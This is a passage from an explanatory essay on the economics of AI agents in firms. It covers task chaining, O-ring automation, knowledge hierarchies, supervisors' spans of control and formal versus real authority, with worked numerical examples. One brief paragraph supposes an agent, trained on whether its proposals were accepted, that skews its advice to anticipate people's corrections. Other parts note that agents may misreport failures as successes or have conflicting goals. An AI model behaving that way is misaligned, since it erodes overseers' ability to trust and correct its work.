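The second test compared occupations that had similar shares of tasks suited to AI but differed in how scattered those tasks were. The economists counted each run of adjacent suitable tasks as one task, then divided the new total by the original number of tasks. In an occupation with 25 tasks, 8 of them suited to AI, this index would be 0.72 if the eight were all adjacent and 1 if no two were. When the economists counted as suitable every task for which AI could halve the time, including tasks that need extra software, the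 coefficient on the index was between −0.14 and −0.23. So if the eight tasks were scattered instead of adjacent, we would expect the share of tasks done with AI to be 4 to 6 percentage points lower, or one or two tasks out of 25. When they counted only the tasks that need no extra software, the coefficients ranged from −0.15 to 0.04 and none was statistically significant, possibly because few tasks met this stricter definition.

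The third test compared similar tasks across occupations. AI was 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. The lower figures come from comparisons within the same detailed type of work. AI did about 13 per cent of all tasks in the data, so even 4 points is a noticeable difference. Whether AI did a task two places away made little difference once the economists allowed for the occupation or the type of work, as we would expect when most chains are so short.

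The made-up order of tasks is an obvious weakness. Demirer and colleagues tried ten other prompts, which produced similar though not identical orders, and the main results held. The revised paper adds 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had recorded in the order they perform them. AI use clusters there too, and AI again does a smaller share of the work in scattered processes. But the economists had to guess which of these steps people do with AI by matching them to O\*NET tasks with similar descriptions, and they labelled only 4 per cent of the steps as done with AI.

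The usage records cover only one AI product, so somebody who writes with Claude and programs with another chatbot appears to program by hand. The economists also counted a task as manual if Anthropic had withheld the details of all its conversations, as it had for nearly a third of the tasks in the records. They don't claim that using AI for one task causes people to use it for neighbouring tasks. Neighbouring tasks may be similar enough that an AI that is good at one is also good at the next.

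The data also don't show whether anybody checked the work between two tasks. A person who uses Claude to build an analysis, reads the result carefully and then uses Claude to draft the report would count as having a chain of two. When the economists looked only at tasks that people mostly handed over to Claude, the association between neighbouring tasks was weaker and often not statistically significant. The tests support the idea that AI use spreads to adjacent tasks, but they don't yet show that this happens because firms are removing checkpoints.

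### What people do with the time they save

In the chaining model, AI saves people time, but they don't use it to do the remaining steps better. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume instead that a worker has a fixed amount of time and spends whatever a machine frees up on the remaining tasks.

Their model takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production, which the economist Michael Kremer described in 1993, the product's value depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, so one badly done task ruins the product. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works.

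Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker divides eight hours between two tasks and does each to a quality of 0.8, so that the two qualities multiply to 0.64. A machine could do the first task to a quality of only 0.75, but if the worker can then use all eight hours to raise the second task to 0.95, the product rises to about 0.71. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Like chaining, it can justify giving a machine a task that a person does better, and it can lead a firm to automate several tasks at once after a small improvement in the technology.

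The two models differ on which tasks benefit. Saved attention can improve any task in the job, but a chain can include only neighbouring tasks. The tests on O\*NET found an association with immediate neighbours and almost none with tasks two places away, which fits chaining better. Both mechanisms could still operate in the same job.

O-ring automation is the more encouraging model for people who plan. If machines do the routine steps, people who still set the goal and judge the result give those tasks more attention. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because each automated task makes the remaining bottlenecks more valuable, but the gain lasts only as long as people keep the bottleneck tasks. They conclude that measures that simply average how exposed each task is to AI will overstate how many workers it displaces.

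### When checks are slow or unreliable

Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. This is plausible if the final output reveals any earlier mistake, as when a program fails to run, but less plausible for a report whose reader has to trace a figure back to the records behind it. Demirer and colleagues reply that even when a longer chain takes more time to check, chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step separately.

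The best distance between checks is much shorter if each check has a fixed cost plus an amount for each step in the chain. At a success rate of 0.9, it falls from ten steps to six if each step adds a tenth of the fixed cost, and to three if each step adds as much as the fixed cost. If the whole cost is proportional to the length of the chain, the firm should check every step. People would then check the work much more often than the original formula suggests.

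The model also has a supervisor who never accepts a bad chain. Suppose instead that she catches nine bad outputs in ten and never rejects a good one, and that the chain has ten steps, each with a success rate of 0.9. If she checks every step, the finished work has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. If she checks only at the end, the chance is about 16 per cent, but she spends less than a quarter as much time. Many firms would accept that trade-off for an internal report, but not for a drug dose.

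A mistake in the second step may be much harder to find by the tenth. If the supervisor catches only seven bad runs in ten, the chance of an error in the finished work rises to about 36 per cent. She also spends less time, because she sends fewer runs back. A firm that measures only its supervisors' time would mistake careless checking for higher productivity.

Even a careful supervisor may add little if she relies on the same information as the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who combine their own information with an AI's and ignore how far the two overlap. In this model, above some level of AI capability, the AI alone makes better decisions than a person who uses it. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the person. The threshold would be higher if people separated what is new in the AI's information from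 what they already know. A data scientist could also look for evidence that the AI didn't use, for instance by phoning a few of the customers who stopped coming back, which may add more than only rereading the agent's own summary.

The formula also treats failures as independent, both from step to step and from attempt to attempt. Assuming that steps fail independently can make a chain look less reliable than it is. If ten steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time and always fail together, the chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent if they fail independently. Assuming that attempts fail independently can make a chain look better than it is, because an agent that has misinterpreted the question will probably do so again, and a supervisor who keeps asking for another attempt could wait a long time.

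In *Management as AI superpower*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a rule of thumb that compares the time a task would take you with the time needed to request, wait for and evaluate the AI's version, given the chance that the result is good enough. His example is GDPval, an OpenAI test made up of professional tasks that took experts an average of seven hours to do and about an hour to check. Judges rated GPT-5.2's work as equal to or better than the experts' 72 per cent of the time, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2. Mollick calculates that someone who tried the AI first on every task, and did the work by hand when it failed, would save about three hours per task.

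His figure leaves about an hour for writing the instructions and waiting, so each attempt takes about two hours of a person's time. After a failure, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above two in seven (about 29 per cent). The chance may be much lower if the AI failed for a reason that still applies. The person should then take the task back, if she still knows how to do it, or find somebody who does.

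## Who handles the cases the machine cannot?

When an agent fails at a task and another attempt is unlikely to help, the task has to go to a person who can do it. Firms had this problem long before they had agents, because all employees sometimes meet cases they can't solve. Asking a more experienced colleague takes that colleague's time, so a firm has to decide which cases to send to the colleague and how many people he or she can support.

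### Passing problems up

Firms often can't send each problem straight to the right specialist, because nobody knows how hard a problem is until somebody has tried it. Garicano (2000) showed in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that a hierarchy is then a natural way to organise the work. Most people learn to solve the common problems and pass the exceptions to a few more knowledgeable people, called solvers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), which adds AI to this theory, quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

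The theory gives a formula for the solver's span of control. Suppose a worker takes one day over each problem and can solve a share z of them alone. A team of n workers then passes up n × (1 − z) problems a day on average. If each one takes a fraction h of the solver's day, whether or not she finds the answer, her day is full when h × n × (1 − z) = 1. Her span is therefore

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

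If a question takes a quarter of a manager's day, she can answer four a day. That lets her support 20 workers if they solve 80 per cent of their problems themselves, or 80 workers if they solve 95 per cent. Faster communication also lets her support more workers, since halving the time per question doubles the number. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that data networks moved decisions up the hierarchy.

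The four questions are harder in the larger team, however, so a solver whose own knowledge doesn't grow becomes less useful as her team grows. If she can solve 98 per cent of all problems and the workers fail at the hardest 20 per cent, she can answer nine in ten of their questions, which adds 3.6 solved problems a day. If they fail only at the hardest 5 per cent, she can answer three in five and adds 2.4. Once the workers can also solve 98 per cent, she adds nothing.

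### Machines as workers and as solvers

*Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005 working paper, published in a journal in 2006) predicts which positions people with different skills will take and what each person will earn. Ide and Talamàs add AI to this kind of economy. They measure a person's knowledge by the share of problems she could solve alone, from 0 to 1. Before AI, the less knowledgeable people become workers and the more knowledgeable become solvers. The best workers team up with the best solvers, because workers who ask few questions let a good solver help a larger team.

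Firms can then rent computing power and turn it into AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. An agent can do routine work under a human solver, answer human workers' questions, or work alone. The model has more agents than people could work with, so some always work alone, and the rent for an agent equals what it would produce alone. Ide and Talamàs call this kind of AI autonomous and compare it with an AI that can only advise, like a coding assistant that suggests lines to a programmer but can't take on a project.

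The table below shows the model's solution for the values that Ide and Talamàs use in their figures. People's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a solver spends half as long on a question as a worker spends on a problem. Pay of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| | Before AI | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425 | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85 | Advice only, knowledge 0.425 | Advice only, knowledge 0.85 |
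|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in routine work | 76.4% | 42.5% | 85.0% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| People working alone | 0% | 10.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People handling exceptions | 23.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 19.3% | 1.8% |
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

The least knowledgeable people do best when AI can only advise. Such AI doesn't compete with them for routine work, and its advice is free because the spare computing power has no other use. Someone who could solve no problems alone can then earn as much as the AI's knowledge is worth. The most knowledgeable people do better with autonomous AI because it gives them cheap workers to support.

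Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, because the latter is idle when nobody needs advice. A government that restricted AI to advice would therefore give up some output, though it would make pay more equal. Autonomous AI also raises total pay, but people whose knowledge matches the AI's always earn less, since they compete with it directly. In the example, a person with knowledge of 0.425 earns 0.58 before an AI with the same knowledge arrives and 0.43 afterwards.

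### Up to the exceptions and back again

The effect of autonomous AI on people's work depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows as much as the workers who previously did the routine work, people move towards handling exceptions. If it knows as much as the solvers who previously handled the exceptions, people move back into routine work.

In the example, the AI has knowledge of 0.425, which is within the range of the former workers (0 to 0.76). It does routine work cheaply and pushes down workers' pay. Firms can then afford more workers, human and AI, and need more solvers to handle their exceptions. The most knowledgeable solvers, those above about 0.70, go to teams of AI agents, which are the best workers available because nobody who knows more than the AI still does routine work under a solver. The human workers need other solvers to ask, and new ones come from among the former workers,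 as everyone between 0.53 and 0.76 moves from routine work to exceptions. The people who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before, which makes them less productive.

An AI with knowledge of 0.85 has as much knowledge as some of the former solvers, so it provides cheap answers as well as cheap labour. Firms use it to answer questions from the least knowledgeable workers, those below about 0.35. Cheap answers make it worthwhile for more people to do routine work. No firm will pay a person with less knowledge than the AI to solve problems, so the former solvers between 0.76 and 0.85 return to routine work. Those above 0.85 still handle the exceptions, and the top 5 per cent or so handle the ones the AI agents cannot solve.

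A person with knowledge of 0.6 is a worker before AI, a solver once the weaker AI arrives, and a worker again once the stronger one does. Her pay hardly changes, at 0.69, 0.68 and 0.70. Ide and Talamàs compare each AI with the economy before AI and do not follow one economy over time, so this sequence assumes that people can change jobs freely as AI improves. Being a solver also takes more knowledge in countries where people know more or communicate more easily, so the same AI might push people towards exceptions in a rich country and into routine work in a poorer one.

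The abstract of Ide and Talamàs's article in the *Journal of Political Economy* covers who gains and what happens to output, but not this movement between jobs. Their May 2025 manuscript describes the movement in its introduction and presents it as a formal proposition. In the abstract of their December 2024 draft, they also state that firms become smaller, less productive and less decentralised with the weaker AI, and the reverse with the stronger one.

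People who know less than the AI keep their jobs in this model only because there is more work than people and machines can do. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where there is more computing power than the work requires. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people go on solving what it can't. In the example with an AI of 0.85, people would still direct machines, but only 15 per cent of people would have work. If the AI could solve everything, there would be no exceptions left for people to handle, and even the most knowledgeable would be worse off.

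### Exceptions that nobody can solve

So far, a solver could do anything her workers could do. AI is different because it can beat an expert at one part of a problem and fail at another that she finds easy. In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024; revised July 2026), a problem may require two kinds of knowledge, one that AI has more of and one that people have more of. The AI tries each problem first, and a person takes the ones it fails at. She can't solve some of these either, and she finds out only by spending time on them.

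Suppose the AI solves 60 of 100 problems and passes the other 40 to a person, who can solve 20 of them, or half. The AI then improves at the kind of knowledge it lacked and solves 20 more problems, including 8 that she could have solved. She now receives only 20 problems and can solve 12 of them, or 60 per cent. Fewer problems need a person, but she solves more of them per hour, and in the model her wage rises.

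Ide and Talamàs warn that the gap between what a human-AI team achieves and what the AI achieves alone, which many experiments measure, need not follow the value of another hour of human work. In this example, the AI and the person at first solve 80 problems together, 20 more than the AI alone. After the AI improves, they solve 92, only 12 more than the AI alone, and an employer could easily mistake the smaller gap for a sign that she contributes less.

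Her wage could also fall. If she could have solved 15 of the 20 problems that the AI learned to solve, she would be left with 5 successes in 20 attempts. The more optimistic result also holds only if she and the AI cannot combine their knowledge on a single problem. If they could combine it fully, she would already have been solving all 20 with the AI's help, and its progress would only take work away from her. Better teamwork lets her and the AI solve more problems now, but makes her easier to replace as the AI improves.

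### When the machine does not ask for help

Each of these models assumes that whoever fails at a problem knows it and passes it on, but an agent that mistakes a failure for a success doesn't ask for help. In the earlier example, the solver has 80 workers who each solve 95 per cent of their problems, so together they fail four times a day. If the workers are AI agents that notice only half of their failures, she gets two questions a day and seems to have time for another 80 agents. With 160 agents she would again answer four questions a day, but another four failures would go out as finished work. A firm that decided how many agents to give her by how busy she was would double her team because the agents were bad at noticing mistakes.

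She could look for these failures herself, but that takes time too. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) starts from the same span formula and examines how an AI that makes mistakes changes the way workers and experts divide the work of checking and passing on problems. We can add checking to the formula to see how much it might matter. Suppose the solver spends 2 per cent of her day checking each piece of work that her agents report as solved.

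| Share of problems that agents solve | Span without checks | Span with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 15 |
| 95% | 80 | 32 |
| 99% | 400 | 45 |

Even if the agents never failed, one supervisor could check the work of only 50. Once agents are fairly reliable, a firm that checks everything gains more from quicker checks than from better agents. Checking only a sample would let each supervisor handle more agents, but some failures would get through.

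The theory also leaves out the part of planning that involves deciding which problems are worth solving. In Ide and Talamàs's model, problems arrive without anyone choosing them. If the retailer's data scientist only completes queries that an agent couldn't, she is a solver, and somebody else, possibly another machine, may have chosen the question. The model also leaves out agents whose goals conflict with the firm's.

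People's knowledge is also fixed, so nobody has to spend years as a worker before becoming a solver. In the example, the weaker AI removes more than two in five of the routine jobs in which future solvers might have learned. If solvers do need that experience, their supply could shrink just as firms need more of them.

### Have managers' teams grown?

There are some signs that people are moving towards handling exceptions, as the theory predicts for a weaker AI. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of lawyers who work on mergers, in which AI took over routine work such as document review and junior lawyers spent more time on clients and legal analysis. They also cite a study of investment banks, where junior analysts had become more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved the juniors. They acknowledge that both are anecdotal. Another study they cite found that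 job postings for entry-level office work fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while postings for executives rose. This fits the theory's prediction for an AI that does workers' jobs, although postings also depend on the economy.

Managers now direct more people. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) describes payroll data from 8,500 small businesses, where each manager had nearly six subordinates, up from a little over three in 2019. Rzeczpospolita's *Rynek nie będzie sprzyjał menedżerom średniego szczebla* (2026) reports figures from the polling firm Gallup for the United States, where the average rose from 10.9 to 12.1 in a year and by about half over a decade. Managers with teams of 25 or more pulled up that average. Quartz's *AI layoffs also mean more and stress work for managers* cites a much larger increase from the research firm Gartner, to three times as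 many subordinates as in 2015. All three sources report an increase, but their figures evidently don't cover the same managers.

AI agents can't have caused most of this, because the increase began before firms had them. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut costs, starting with middle managers. In the small businesses, much of the change came when a manager left and a remaining one took over the team. This widens a manager's span even if team members ask as many questions as before.

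In the theory, AI can widen or narrow a solver's span, the number of workers she supports. In the example above, the most knowledgeable solver supports about 8.5 workers before AI. She supports about 13 with the stronger AI but only 3.5 with the weaker AI, because the weaker agents know less than the people she used to work with.

A manager can also be given more subordinates than she has time for. Gallup found that nearly all middle managers have work of their own, which takes 37 to 40 per cent of their time. If the solver in the first example kept only 60 per cent of her day for questions, she could support 12 workers instead of 20. A manager who goes from 10.9 subordinates to 12.1 can avoid spending more time on them only if each needs about a tenth less of it. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, links larger teams to more stress and burnout among managers. At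 least some firms therefore seem to have enlarged teams without reducing the work that each subordinate brings to the manager.

Some large companies have tied the cuts to AI more directly. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among the firms removing layers of middle management as AI spread. Citigroup cut its management layers from thirteen to eight, according to iDNES.cz's *Šéfů ubývá, AI přibývá. Firmy ruší střední management, sází na umělou inteligenci*, a Czech article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Gartner forecast that a fifth of American companies would use AI to flatten their structures by the end of 2026. But that June, Fortune (2026) still described the practice as far from mainstream and concentrated in companies with advanced digital systems.

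Such companies may be quicker than others both to adopt AI and to cut managers, so a list of them can't show that one caused the other. A better test would follow many firms over time, as the Canadian research on robots did for five years. A similar study of AI agents would also have to count the agents, because in the theory a solver's span includes every machine whose exceptions she handles. Surveys of managers count the people who report to them, so a data scientist who directs fifty agents and no people would not appear as a manager.

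## Who decides in practice, the planner or the machine?

A data scientist who directs fifty AI agents may have the right to reject anything they produce, but she can't study all of it. If she approves most of their proposals without looking closely, the agents in effect make most of the decisions. Economists described this problem long before AI agents existed, in firms where subordinates knew more than their bosses.

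### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse what a subordinate proposes. But if she knows too little to pick something better, and expects the proposal to serve her reasonably well, she does best to approve it. (Economists call the subordinate an "agent" whether or not any AI is involved. To avoid confusion, he is "the subordinate" here.)

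In their model, the two of them look for a project to carry out. The projects look alike beforehand and some would be very bad, so neither person wants to pick one blindly. The boss finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

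(1 − E) × e

If the boss is informed with probability 0.6 and the subordinate with probability 0.5, the boss decides in 60 per cent of cases and the subordinate in 20 per cent. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the boss decides in 10 per cent of cases and the subordinate in 81 per cent, although the boss's formal authority hasn't changed.

The boss chooses how much time to spend informing herself, and she may have good reason to spend little. Suppose her favourite project is worth B to her, and she can expect a share α of that value from the subordinate's favourite. If she learns nothing and approves what he proposes, she still gets eαB on average, where e is the chance that he is informed. Being informed is therefore worth only (1 − eα)B to her, which shrinks as he becomes better informed or his preferences move closer to hers.

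Suppose that being informed with probability E takes time worth ½E² × B to her. Her best choice is then E = 1 − eα.

| Chance that subordinate is informed (e) | Share of value she gets from his choice (α) | Her best chance of being informed (E) | He decides | She decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 65% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 81% | 10% |

If she informed herself as often in the second row as in the first, the chosen projects would be worth 0.89B on average instead of 0.80B, but she would lose 0.14B in extra time. She knowingly accepts somewhat worse decisions because better ones would take too much time. A data scientist who stops reading an agent's analyses closely once the agent has improved may be making the same calculation.

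The calculation depends on α, which the boss in the model knows but a data scientist has to estimate from the cases she examines well enough to disagree. Suppose she believes α is 1, as in the last row, but half of the agent's proposals are worthless to her. Since she is informed in only one case in ten, she will catch a worthless proposal in 4.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent if she were informed in six cases in ten. Her trust in the agent leads her to check less, which makes it harder for her to discover that the trust is misplaced. Her decisions are worth about 0.5B on average, when the right amount of attention for an agent like this would have brought them to 0.75B.

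Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. An agent that can delete customer records does not fit this assumption, so approving its proposals unread would be much harder to defend.

### Busy bosses and short deadlines

The more subordinates a boss has, the less attention each one gets. In Aghion and Tirole's version with several subordinates, the burden on her depends on the total attention she gives them. With four such subordinates, the boss in the second row of the table would still give 0.28 in total, or 0.07 to each. Each would then decide about 84 per cent of his own cases.

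With human subordinates, it can help if the boss is too busy to interfere. A subordinate has less reason to look for good projects if he expects his boss to overrule him. He would not believe a promise to leave him alone, because she will want to overrule him whenever she knows better. Her being too busy to interfere is more convincing. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should therefore give a boss so many subordinates that adding one more would lower profit if nobody's behaviour changed.

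Overloading a supervisor probably doesn't lead her subordinates to show more initiative when they are AI agents. An agent doesn't search less thoroughly after a data scientist rejects three of its proposals, unless its developers train it to do so. Overloading the data scientist still reduces her control, but the firm gets no extra initiative from the agents.

Deadlines also shift decisions to whoever prepares the proposal. Suppose an agent proposes a promotion that can run for the next 24 hours, and the shop earns nothing from it while the data scientist investigates. She expects the agent's version to bring in 80 per cent of what the best version would, and each hour of work gives her roughly a 10 per cent chance of finding the best version. By Aghion and Tirole's condition, investigating would be worthwhile only if the promotion could run for more than 40 hours, so she should approve it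 immediately. If she expected the agent's version to bring in only 50 per cent, she should be willing to investigate for up to 14 hours.

Instead of approving everything in advance or giving up control, a boss can let the subordinate act and step in afterwards, at some cost. If reversing a campaign costs $5,000, she will tolerate one that is worth $2,000 less than the best one and reverse one that is worth $10,000 less. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and it gives the subordinate more freedom than prior approval but less than full delegation. It is of little use for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a confidential file to a customer.

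In the model, a firm can give a subordinate formal authority that the boss can't take back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argued that this isn't possible inside a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Their account seems to describe AI agents better, since the firm can withdraw an agent's permissions whenever it likes. If machines come to make most decisions, people will probably still have every formal right they have today.

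### Deciding after hearing biased advice

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a planner who knows less than the operator often does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice and decide herself, because an operator who wants something different from what she wants will distort the advice. Delegating is better as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

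Suppose a retailer's marketing manager knows how much the firm should spend on winning back customers. His boss knows only that the right amount is between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. The manager always wants to spend $100,000 more than the right amount, so if he decides, the firm overspends by $100,000.

If he only advises, his boss will subtract $100,000 from whatever figure he names. He knows this and names a higher figure, so she subtracts more, until she learns nothing from a precise figure. He can still credibly send a vaguer message. In the standard version of this model, where losses grow with the square of the error, that message can only be whether the right amount is above or below $300,000. She then spends $650,000 or $150,000, with a typical (root mean square) error of about $175,000. That is more than the $100,000 he would overspend, so she should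 let him decide. If he wanted to overspend by $300,000, even the vague message would not be credible. She would then do slightly better to ignore him and spend $500,000, with a typical error of about $289,000, than to let him decide.

The argument applies only if the adviser anticipates what the boss will do with the advice. If a program's forecasts are always $100,000 too high, and stay that way whether or not anyone corrects them, the boss can subtract $100,000 and still make the decision. An AI agent could be more like the marketing manager if its developers trained it on whether people accepted its proposals, because that would reward it for adjusting its proposals to allow for their corrections.

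As a compromise, the boss could let the subordinate propose projects but keep a veto. According to Dessein, this typically leaves the boss worse off than full delegation unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this. In its model, a veto is better however large the conflict, provided that it deters the subordinate from proposing poor projects he would otherwise have carried out, and that such projects are common enough. The disagreement is about whether a subordinate who expects a veto reshapes good proposals to get them through, which makes the veto harmful, or drops bad ones, which makes it useful.

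A manager can also limit the worker's options in advance. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) tested this in a laboratory experiment. A manager and a worker had to settle on project A, B or C, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, A was best for the manager and C was best for the worker, while B was a compromise. The manager could either decide after receiving a message from the worker, or rule out some projects and let the worker choose from the rest.

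The value of ruling out projects depends on how often the manager's and worker's interests align. With the experiment's payoffs and a 60 per cent chance of alignment, a manager who lets a self-interested worker choose freely earns 60 points on average. If she rules out C, she earns 70, because avoiding the worst choice outweighs losing some good ones. If she also rules out B, she earns 64.

Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But managers often kept the decision and relied on messages from workers, and whether they delegated was not clearly related to how well interests were aligned. Relying on messages worked better than the standard theory suggests, because workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest number of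 managers who took messages at face value could help explain this, since such managers give even a strategic worker a reason to keep messages meaningful.

Those findings about honesty may not apply to software, but the arithmetic of limits still does. The retailer could let an agent choose any discount up to 10 per cent and make it unable to offer more. The data scientist could set that limit without knowing anything about individual customers, and it would take less of her attention than the other ways of keeping control.

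### Giving a decision to AI can make people investigate less

A firm choosing whether a person or an AI makes a decision also has to consider how that choice affects the person's effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies a firm whose AI makes choices closer to what the firm wants, while its employee has to make an effort to learn which option is best. When the firm wants that effort, it is more likely to let the employee decide. It may also invest less in making the AI reliable, and may adopt a biased AI.

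A firm may want a less reliable AI, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the AI's choice is worth 1 to the firm whenever it has an answer, and the employee's choice is worth 0.8 because her preferences differ a little from the firm's. Suppose also that she works just hard enough that her chance of finding a good option equals the chance that the firm will use it. Without AI, she always finds one and the firm gets 0.8. Now the firm brings in an AI that can answer half of the cases, and uses her choice only in the other half. She works less, and her chance of finding a good option falls to one half. The firm then gets 0.5 from the AI plus 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 from her, or 0.7 in total. The AI has to answer more than three quarters of the cases before the firm gains anything.

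Under these assumptions, a mediocre AI with too much authority can be worse than no AI. How often this happens depends on how much people reduce their effort when they expect to be overruled, which can't be determined from the theory. Someone who takes pride in her work, or is accountable for the result, might still investigate just as carefully.

Automation can also move decisions between people. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) uses the example of a car company that makes petrol cars and is developing electric ones. The company has to decide how far to favour the electric division. The manager of that division knows how much the market has changed, but he cares more about his own division. His executive cares about both divisions equally but doesn't know this. She can let him make an informed but biased decision, or decide herself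 without the information he has.

In the model, the output of a person's task depends on how well the company's decision suits the division, while an automated task produces the same output regardless. If the executive decides herself, she automates the electric division, where an uninformed decision would do the most damage. If the manager decides, she automates the petrol division to protect it from his bias. As the company gets more automation, she becomes more likely to take the decision herself, so the manager loses authority even though his own job hasn't been automated.

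The effect may be small. Suppose the manager gives the petrol division 40 per cent as much weight as his own. Solving the model's equations shows that the executive should let him decide until she can automate half of one division's tasks, and should decide herself after that. With no automation, delegating reduces the losses from unsuitable decisions by only about 5 per cent. When she can automate 60 per cent of one division's tasks, deciding herself reduces them by less than 1 per cent, so she could reasonably choose either arrangement for other reasons.

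Bloom and colleagues found that information technology goes with more autonomy for plant managers, which seems to conflict with this prediction. But the software they studied gave managers information, whereas automation in this model makes managers' information less important. An AI agent could do both. It could also make output less predictable, which would undermine the mechanism, because the mechanism depends on machines being more predictable than people.

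Centralisation also affects what the executive hears. In their April 2021 version, Dogan and colleagues let the manager send reports to the executive, and found that more automation makes these reports less informative in a centralised firm. Aghion and Tirole had already shown that a subordinate may keep quiet to avoid being overruled. In their model, he shares early information only if the fraction of his favourite project's value that he can expect from the boss's choice is greater than his own chance of being informed. Subordinates who are more likely to be informed can therefore be less willing to share. For example, a subordinate who can expect 80 per cent of the value shares if his chance of being informed is 50 per cent, but keeps quiet if it is 90 per cent.

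### How well do people choose what to hand over?

These theories assume that people know how much they know. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this assumption by having people and an AI identify what pictures showed. The researchers compared four arrangements, which they describe in *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019): the AI worked alone, people worked alone, people could pass images to the AI, or the AI could pass images to people.

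In Fügener and colleagues' study of an image task, the AI alone did better than people alone. When the AI passed the images it was uncertain about to a person, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, the combined result was no better than the AI's alone. The researchers calculated that people could have outperformed every other arrangement if they had delegated well, because some images that were hard for the AI were easy for people.

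Participants tried to follow the strategy the researchers gave them for delegating to the AI, but failed because they could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong. The experiments didn't support another possible explanation, that people dislike relying on algorithms, as the participants appeared to appreciate the AI's help.

Suppose an AI would classify 80 of 100 images correctly. A person keeps the 50 she feels sure about and gets 40 of them right, where the AI would have got 43. The team scores 77, which is worse than the AI alone, even though she was right four times in five. Suppose instead the AI passes on the 20 images it is least sure about, of which it would have got 8 right. If she gets 11 of them right, the team scores 83. Her overall accuracy matters less than whether she does better than the AI on the images she handles.

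The images in these experiments came one at a time, and the AI could measure its uncertainty about each. An agent that doesn't notice its own failures would be worse at choosing which cases to pass on. The weakness on the human side is harder to dismiss as outdated, because as AI improves, people outperform it in fewer cases and have to identify those cases more precisely.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar problem among people checking facts. Participants gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement rather than because they underestimated the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

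People who slightly overestimate their own accuracy can lose all the benefit of good advice. Suppose a person judges 70 per cent of claims correctly, an AI judges 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right 63 per cent of the time, so she should follow it. But if she believes her own accuracy is 85 per cent, she will think the AI has only a 41 per cent chance of being right and keep her own answer. Her accuracy then stays at 70 per cent, the same as without the AI, even though she judged the AI's accuracy correctly.

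The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from automating the confident cases, while assisting people with AI added a negligible amount. As in the arrangement that worked best for images, the machine's confidence determines which cases a person sees.

That result weakens the idea that people plan and machines execute, because deciding who handles each case is part of planning. People can still choose how confident the machine must be to keep a case, and they can check a sample of the cases it keeps. But they would be setting a rule for dividing the work that the machine would then apply.

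### When overriding the machine helps

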